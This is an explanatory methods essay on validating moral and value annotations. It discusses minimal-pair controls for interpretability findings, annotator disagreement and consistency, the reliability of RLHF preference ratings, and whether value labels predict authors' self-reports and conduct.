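The two versions in each pair have the same number of tokens and differ in one to three of them. The moral pairs and the controls use the same four sentence templates in similar proportions, and their edits are similar in size and position. In an older set of pairs, the edits averaged 4.2 tokens in the moral pairs and 7.7 in the controls added for comparison, so a component that reacted to the size of an edit could have seemed to react to the subject matter.

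Five annotators then rated 242 pairs. Liga and colleagues didn't tell them which standard a pair was meant to illustrate, that the pairs formed groups, or what the researchers expected to find. For each pair, the annotators chose the better version and said whether anyone's conduct or work was being judged. If so, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference between the versions involved each of the five standards. They could rate several standards highly, so they didn't have to assign each pair to a single category.

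The team had set its rule for keeping pairs before collecting any ratings. At least four of the five annotators had to choose the intended better version, and at least four had to identify the intended kind of standard (moral, non-moral or none). The median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the rest.

| Kind of pair | Rated | Kept | Mean moral rating of kept pairs |
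|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 89 | 80 | 2.8 |
| Other standards | 113 | 107 | 0.2 |
| Descriptive | 40 | 40 | – |

The rule guarantees some gap between the first two means, but it rejected only 15 pairs, and the gap is far wider than the rule requires. In the rejected pairs, annotators found a second standard about equally relevant.

The team kept 37 pairs intended to be about prudence, but only 15 met its test for being mainly about prudence, because annotators thought many were also about evidence. Alpha was 0.977 for which version was better and 0.738 for the standard, but only 0.335 for how much worse the worse version was. Liga and colleagues caution that this agreement shows that people see the contrast the team built, but not that the contrast fits any theory's classification.

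### What the controls revealed

The team then looked at attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each of 14 models, it had already found ten heads that affected the model's answer to moral prompts. To measure a head's effect, it copied the head's output from the better version of a pair into the model's processing of the worse version and recorded how much the answer changed.

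The ten heads looked specialised for moral judgement when compared on moral pairs and the original descriptive controls. In 13 of the 14 models, their share of the total effect was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large on moral pairs as on the controls. But their share was about the same on moral pairs as on the new pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, with a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). When the prompt didn't contain the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

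The word itself explained another apparent success. The team had also collected "features", recurring patterns in a model's internal activity, that separated moral from neutral prompts. But the moral prompts had ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones had ended in "is typically". In one model, the team exchanged the endings and measured how active the features were:

| Content of the phrase | Ending in "morally" | Ending in a neutral word |
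|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The activities in the original comparison were 0.150 and 0.001, a difference of 0.149. We can split this difference into the effects of content and word by averaging each effect over both versions of the other. Changing the content from neutral to moral raises activity by 0.054 with "morally" and by 0.006 without it, or 0.030 on average. Changing the word to "morally" raises it by 0.143 for moral phrases and by 0.095 for neutral ones, or 0.119 on average. The word therefore accounts for about 80% of the difference. The new pairs confirmed the pattern. With "morally" at the end, descriptive phrases about things like a harvest activated the features at 70% to 99% of the level for moral phrases.

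When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", every model favoured the annotators' standard in 81–92% of cases, so these results don't mean that the models can't recognise a moral matter. Only the components identified by comparison with neutral text were less specific than their names suggest.

A team can apply the same two controls to a value label. Suppose annotators mark "care" on 90% of texts that condemn cruelty and 5% of weather reports. If they also mark it on 60% of texts that condemn bad manners or shoddy building work, much of the label reflects general disapproval. To check the influence of the word "care", the team can fill in all four cells of the table above with texts that have both the value and the word, only one of them, or neither. Comparing only the texts that have both with those that have neither would attribute the word's effect to the value.

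### Named people and other cues

In real texts, the influence of names and loaded words is hard to isolate from that of everything else the writer says. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied such words in the two moral foundations corpora, from Twitter and Reddit, and in about 9,000 arguments labelled for human values. They measured disagreement on each text by the entropy of its labels, which is zero if all annotators agree and highest if they are evenly split. They then used regression to see which properties of the texts predicted disagreement.

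Named entities (people, places and organisations) were associated with more disagreement between annotators on Reddit but more agreement on Twitter. Falk and Lapesa suggest that a name often dominates a short tweet and makes its moral point easy to interpret. Annotators may also share an opinion of the person named and respond to that, in which case the higher agreement would be a reason to doubt the labels. One of Falk and Lapesa's examples is a tweet that urges people to remind Donald Trump what respect and integrity mean, and calls humility and compassion necessary in a leader. Two annotators chose care and one chose fairness. Their views of Trump may have influenced their choices, or one of them may have given "compassion" more weight than "integrity".

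Annotators also disagreed more about longer and more complex texts. In the two moral foundations corpora, they disagreed more about ironic texts and less about texts that told a story. Emotional language also predicted disagreement, though some measures of it predicted more disagreement in some datasets and less in others. Together, the textual properties explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement for the arguments, 10% for Reddit and 18% for Twitter. Names and value-loaded words accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of this on Reddit and 2.7 on Twitter.

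The study can't show that a name changes anyone's label. Tweets with names may differ from other tweets in many ways, and a cue that moved every annotator's label in the same direction would leave no disagreement to measure. A team could detect such a cue by replacing "Donald Trump" with "Joe Biden", or with the name of an invented mayor, and giving the versions to different annotators. If annotators choose "care" more often with one name than another, they are responding partly to the person. For other values, the name may be relevant. A promise to stand by a president could express loyalty to one's own side when the writer's party is in power and something else when it isn't, so the team has to work out for each value whether changing the name should change the label.

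### When an edit changes more than it should

Very few edits change only one thing. Replacing "his brother" with "a stranger" removes regular contact, but also removes family duty and makes the gift more surprising. The motive pair has a similar problem, since "was worried about her" is warmer than "wanted her parking permit". An annotator who judges by tone could give the expected labels for the wrong reason.

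The team can set the two features against each other:

- Dan drove his wretched sister to the clinic because he was worried about her.
- Dan drove his darling sister to the clinic because he wanted her parking permit.

If people who don't know the purpose of the edit find the second version warmer, annotators who follow the motive should now give the opposite label from those who follow the tone. For the beneficiary, the team can vary contact among unrelated people by comparing a neighbour Dan sees daily with one he has never met. It can do the same within the family by comparing a brother who lives next door with one who left home before Dan was born. If the label changes in both pairs, family duty is no longer a good explanation.

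Even a careful design can leave a difference that nobody planned. Liga and colleagues found that their ten heads contributed about a fifth more on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence than on descriptive pairs, which suggested that the heads responded to judgements of conduct. But the descriptive pairs were all about things, while the others were about people's actions. The team therefore added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person through no doing of their own, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt didn't include "morally", the heads contributed as much on these pairs as on those about conduct, which showed that the earlier difference had come from the presence of a person.

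The same study includes a tighter edit, similar to the beneficiary pair. It compares driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" and "your own seatbelt", so only the person at risk changes. Most of the models gave moral words a higher probability when the child was at risk. But the study has only 23 such comparisons, and language models, rather than people, checked them.

### Who decides the expected label

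An annotator who gives an unexpected label may be right. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 pairs built from the ETHICS dataset. Half of the edits were meant to reverse the moral judgement and half to leave it unchanged. Three team members independently checked each pair, and the team validated the edits for grammar and realism. But a grammatical, realistic pair can still have a debatable answer. For example, some edits change who performs the act, and whether that should reverse the judgement is a moral question that agreement among the people who built the set can't settle.

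Edits meant to change nothing can be just as debatable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* treats a change in point of view as preserving the content of a dilemma, but such a change can turn a man's admission ("I shouted at her") into a bystander's accusation ("he shouted at her"). A reader could reasonably judge the two differently, so some of the 24.3% may not be errors.

For benevolence, the team can take most expected labels from Schwartz's definition and drop the pairs that the definition doesn't settle. It shouldn't take the labels from its own codebook, because annotators who follow the codebook will pass every test written from it, even if its definition differs from Schwartz's. For example, if the codebook defines benevolence as helping others, the expected label won't change when the brother becomes a stranger.

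### Passing and failing

A failed pair is more informative than a passed one. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because nobody can write every possible edit of a text. If annotators still choose "benevolence" after a sound edit makes the motive selfish, the label doesn't capture part of its construct. If they change the label as expected, they are sensitive to motive in texts of that kind, but they may still ignore the beneficiary or be swayed by a cue that the team never varied.

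The number of pairs also limits the conclusion. If 20 pairs that vary the beneficiary all pass, the true failure rate for such pairs could still be as high as 14%, because a label that fails 14% of the time would pass 20 in a row about once in 20 attempts (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 100 passes, the limit falls to 3%. Both figures assume that the pairs are a fair sample of the texts the team will label. Short sentences written to isolate one feature are usually clearer than rambling posts that mix several motives, so annotators who pass on the sentences may do worse on the posts.

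## Evidence from annotators' reasons, authors and behaviour

A minimal pair can only test a feature that the team thought of changing. If annotators explain their labels, they may mention features the team missed, and the team may find that some of the agreement between annotators was accidental.

Suppose two annotators both label the sentence about cooking for the families at the shelter as benevolence. One explains, "You don't give up a Saturday for strangers, so these must be friends." The other explains, "The cook has never met these people, so it's benevolent." Their labels match, but their reasons contradict each other. The first annotator applies Schwartz's definition of benevolence but assumes a friendship that the text doesn't mention, while the second describes what Schwartz calls universalism. On a text about a donation to earthquake survivors abroad, the first would choose universalism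 and the second benevolence.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

A team can have annotators think aloud as they read, explain each label afterwards, or mark the words they based it on. Thinking aloud brings out considerations that annotators weigh and then reject, but it is slow and may make them more careful than usual. A later explanation takes less time, but may only justify a choice made on impulse. The team can check an explanation with a minimal pair. If an annotator says regular contact mattered, removing it from the text should change their label.

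Marked words are the easiest to compare across hundreds of texts, but they reveal less about how annotators interpreted the text. Both annotators of the shelter sentence might mark "the families at the shelter", even if one thought the families were friends and the other thought they were strangers.

Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *MFTCXplain*, collected marked words for 3,000 tweets in Portuguese, Italian, Persian and English, about half of them hate speech. The team split each of the five moral foundations into a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm. Annotators gave each moral tweet up to three of these ten labels and highlighted the shortest pieces of text that expressed each one. Two people annotated the Portuguese tweets:

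| Kappa between the two annotators | Labels |
|---|---|
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Care, harm, fairness, cheating, betrayal, authority, purity |
| Above 0.80 | Loyalty, subversion, degradation, non-moral |

The team compared the highlighted passages using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that both annotators marked by the number that either marked. If each marks five words and they share four, the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The index was 0.59, 0.63 and 0.55 for the three sets of passages. The paper's overall figure of 0.631 appears to average these with F1 scores, a measure that gives higher values for the same partial overlap. The annotators therefore marked mostly the same words, and some of the remaining difference may only be about where a phrase begins and ends.

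Both the kappas and the overlap describe the annotations after a round of discussion, which the team says improved them, so neither shows how often the two annotators had independently relied on the same words.

The other three languages had one annotator each, so nearly two thirds of the tweets have no agreement figures. In the English part, the annotator labelled "No one should suffer just because they're different" as harm. A second annotator might have chosen fairness and marked "just because they're different". Having one annotator per language also makes the languages hard to compare. The Persian tweets contain 3,329 words in the authority category and the Italian tweets only 194, although the two collections are about the same size. The difference could come from the tweets, which the team took from different sources, or from the two annotators' habits.

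### Repeating the task

If an annotator gives the same item a different label two weeks later, the first label can't have been based on a firm reason. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowd workers label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again after two weeks. The table compares how often annotators agreed with one another and with their own earlier labels.

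| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Is a post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is a text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The annotators disagreed with one another 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time. If they had all had the same leanings and only answered inconsistently, the two rates would have been equal. Inconsistency could therefore account for about three quarters of the disagreement between people.

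These rates are probably higher than in ordinary data, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. None of the tasks involved value labels, and 16 people is a small sample. However, an earlier experiment on hate speech with a similar interval found almost the same self-agreement, 74.5%.

Abercrombie and colleagues also tried to explain why labels varied. Two researchers classified the items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, but their kappas ranged from only 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks, and the classification didn't explain the annotators' consistency. Even experts apparently can't reliably infer annotators' reasons from the items, which makes it more important to ask the annotators.

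### Whether annotators have a settled opinion

People may also waver because they have no settled opinion to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Drawing on decades of survey research, it distinguishes two kinds of unreliable response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion but wants to cooperate. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

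Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of model replies, in which an annotator rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a model's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

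The team had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% that counted as non-attitudes is not an estimate for all the ratings in PRISM. All the cases with generic content, such as greetings, counted as non-attitudes, while most of those with value-laden content counted as constructed preferences. The clearest evidence that annotators had no opinion therefore concerns small talk more than the value judgements that are the paper's main concern.

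The second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to those judgements. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a language model are. For three pairs of requests that the team considered equivalent in meaning, the same annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases and within 15 points in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs is a small sample, and not all are clearly equivalent. One pair matches a question about taking an app apart "without exploiting" it with a question from someone studying penetration testing.

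The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from how consistency was measured, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

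A defender of current practice could accept all these findings and still use the data. An annotator who prefers one answer to another three times out of four has a weak preference, and a statistical model with separate terms for each annotator and item can estimate its strength. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but reply that no model can recover an opinion from someone who has none, and that the inconsistency they found leans towards lower harm ratings instead of cancelling out. They also say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve the trained models. Their evidence is therefore a good reason not to call every rating a human value, but it doesn't yet show that developers should discard the ratings.

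Value labels are less exposed to the problem of missing opinions, because an annotator can recognise benevolence in a text without having a view about benevolence. But Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that annotators may interpret the same criterion differently, which applies directly to value labels. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can apply their own reading consistently, as can the annotator who thinks benevolence means helping strangers, so repeating the task won't expose the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criterion, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

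### What labels should predict about authors

A label meant to describe the author should fit facts about the author that the annotators never saw. The table gives three predictions for benevolence, each with a rival explanation and a way to test it.

| Evidence | Prediction | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups expected to differ | Women's texts receive more benevolence labels than men's, because women rate benevolence higher on average in surveys | Topic: women may write more about their families | Have both groups write about the same subject |
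| Authors' questionnaires | Authors whose texts receive more labels say benevolence matters more to them | Politeness: people who want to fit in may write kindly in public | Measure politeness and conformity too, and include private texts |
| Later conduct | Authors whose texts receive more labels later do more for friends and relatives | Opportunity: they may simply have more friends to help and write about | Compare people with similar social circles and similar past helping |

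A label that describes only the text doesn't imply any of these predictions. The team could instead test it by comparing kinds of text that should differ, such as letters the same people wrote to relatives and to the council, again keeping the topic constant.

In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) tested the predictions about groups and questionnaires. Their dictionary links 1,068 words to Schwartz's ten values. Software counts these words in an author's texts and compares how often each value's words appear with how often value words appear overall. Two runs on the same text always give the same score.

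The prediction about gender held for benevolence. Women used more benevolence words than men, with correlations of 0.30 in published fiction, 0.23 in personal blogs and 0.17 in essays. But benevolence words also correlated at 0.57 with words about family, so topic could explain at least part of the difference. A team could check whether family words correlate with gender at about 0.40 (0.23 / 0.57), the level needed to explain the whole correlation in blogs.

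The results for universalism make the topic explanation more plausible. Women also rate universalism higher than men in surveys, but they used fewer universalism words in all three collections. If women wrote more about family and less about public affairs, they would use more benevolence words and fewer universalism words regardless of what they valued. Ponizovskiy and colleagues similarly suggest that public discussions of social issues may be less welcoming to women.

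### Authors' descriptions of their own values

For the questionnaire test, Ponizovskiy and colleagues used two kinds of text: essays in which people described their values and recent behaviour, and ordinary Facebook posts. Several hundred writers of each kind had also completed Schwartz's value survey. The table shows how the use of benevolence words in their texts correlated with five of their self-rated values.

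| Self-rated value | Essays | Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Conformity | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Tradition | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Universalism | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Self-direction | −0.28 | −0.20 |

In the essays, benevolence words predicted conformity about as well as they predicted benevolence. On Facebook, they predicted conformity and tradition better than benevolence. This comparison across values, which a multitrait-multimethod matrix requires, favours the politeness explanation, although the 0.18 alone would give the dictionary modest support. Ponizovskiy and colleagues speculate that people are encouraged to express benevolence in public, which makes expressing it a sign of conformity.

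Random noise doesn't explain the low figures well. Bloggers' centred scores correlated from one year to the next at between 0.16 for power and 0.63 for tradition. Even if the Facebook scores for benevolence were only as repeatable as the blog scores for power, correcting for this would raise the 0.07 to just 0.18.

The correlation between text and self-report was higher for other values. In the essays, it was 0.31 for tradition, 0.29 for universalism and 0.23 for self-direction. Correlations were significant for seven of the ten values in the essays and six on Facebook, but those for power, security and conformity were not significant in either. Ponizovskiy and colleagues consider correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 adequate because language-based measures typically achieve about that. This standard is fair for comparing tools but low for describing an individual, since a correlation of 0.2 leaves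 96% of the variance in self-ratings unexplained.

The dictionary's predictions of how each person ranked the ten values looked better, with an average correlation of 0.41 for essays and 0.33 for Facebook, partly because most people rank values in a similar order. A method that predicted the average ranking for everyone would also do well. After the team removed the part of the ranking that people share, the correlations fell to 0.20 for essays and 0.10 for Facebook. In an earlier study that the team cites, people who knew the person well achieved 0.66.

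*Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) later found similarly weak relations with the same dictionary. Participants wrote about episodes from their lives, and the correlation between text and self-report, averaged across the ten values, was 0.07 among 106 people and 0.12 among 152. When another 150 people wrote stories in response to ambiguous material, the average was 0.01, so asking people to write about themselves seems to help a little.

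Language models can use context that a word count ignores. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, writing an average of 159 messages each. A language model then used the chats to predict their answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Yun and colleagues report moderate alignment with the participants' own answers, though the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. The sample is too small to establish much about any single value. If predicted and self-rated benevolence correlated at 0.40 across 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about zero to 0.7.

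Thirteen of the 20 participants ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. This is weaker evidence than the questionnaire because the participants had seen the model's explanations of its conclusions. Yun and colleagues warn that such explanations can lead people to rely on the model too much.

### Why predicting conduct isn't enough

Authors' conduct, unlike a questionnaire, doesn't depend on what they say about themselves, but a label can predict conduct without measuring the value it names. Suppose benevolence correlates at 0.50 with how much people later help their friends, and politeness correlates with benevolence at 0.60 but has no other connection with helping. A label that measures only politeness will then correlate with helping at 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, the same as a noisy but otherwise sound label that correlates with benevolence at 0.60.

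To separate the two labels, the team can measure politeness independently and hold it constant. The politeness label then no longer correlates with helping, while the benevolence label still correlates with helping at about 0.22. This works only if the team measures politeness well, because a poor measure would leave some of the influence of politeness in the results. The team also has to measure the right rival explanation, and it may have overlooked others, such as how much free time people have.

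Studies of moral language also show that the method that best predicts people's values is not necessarily the best measure of the values their writing expresses. In their coding guide, Trager and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kennedy and colleagues that compared people's Facebook posts with their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. Words about care, fairness and purity were associated with the corresponding concerns, but words about authority and loyalty were not. Methods that used all of a person's words, including the topics they wrote about, predicted moral concerns significantly better than explicitly moral words did. Someone's posts about their children, for example, may help predict their concern for care even if none of the posts expresses it. A team that chose its labelling method by predictive accuracy alone could therefore choose one that predicts a writer's concerns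 well but describes the text poorly.

It also matters which behaviour the labels are tested against. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), a study of values and behaviour in language models, includes the Paired Charity Game, in which players weigh money for themselves against a contribution to others. Giving to charity is a reasonable test of concern for others in general, but gifts to strangers fit universalism better than benevolence. A team testing benevolence labels should therefore record help for friends and relatives separately from help for strangers. Benevolence labels should better predict help for friends and relatives, while universalism labels should better predict help for strangers. Labels that captured only general kindness or politeness would be unlikely to produce both results.

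Accurate labels may also predict conduct poorly, because someone who cares deeply about her friends may do little for them if she is ill or works nights. The team can reduce this problem by recording many acts over several months and asking people what prevented them from helping. If the labels still don't predict help for friends among people who had the time and opportunity, the team has good reason to doubt that the labels describe the authors' benevolence.
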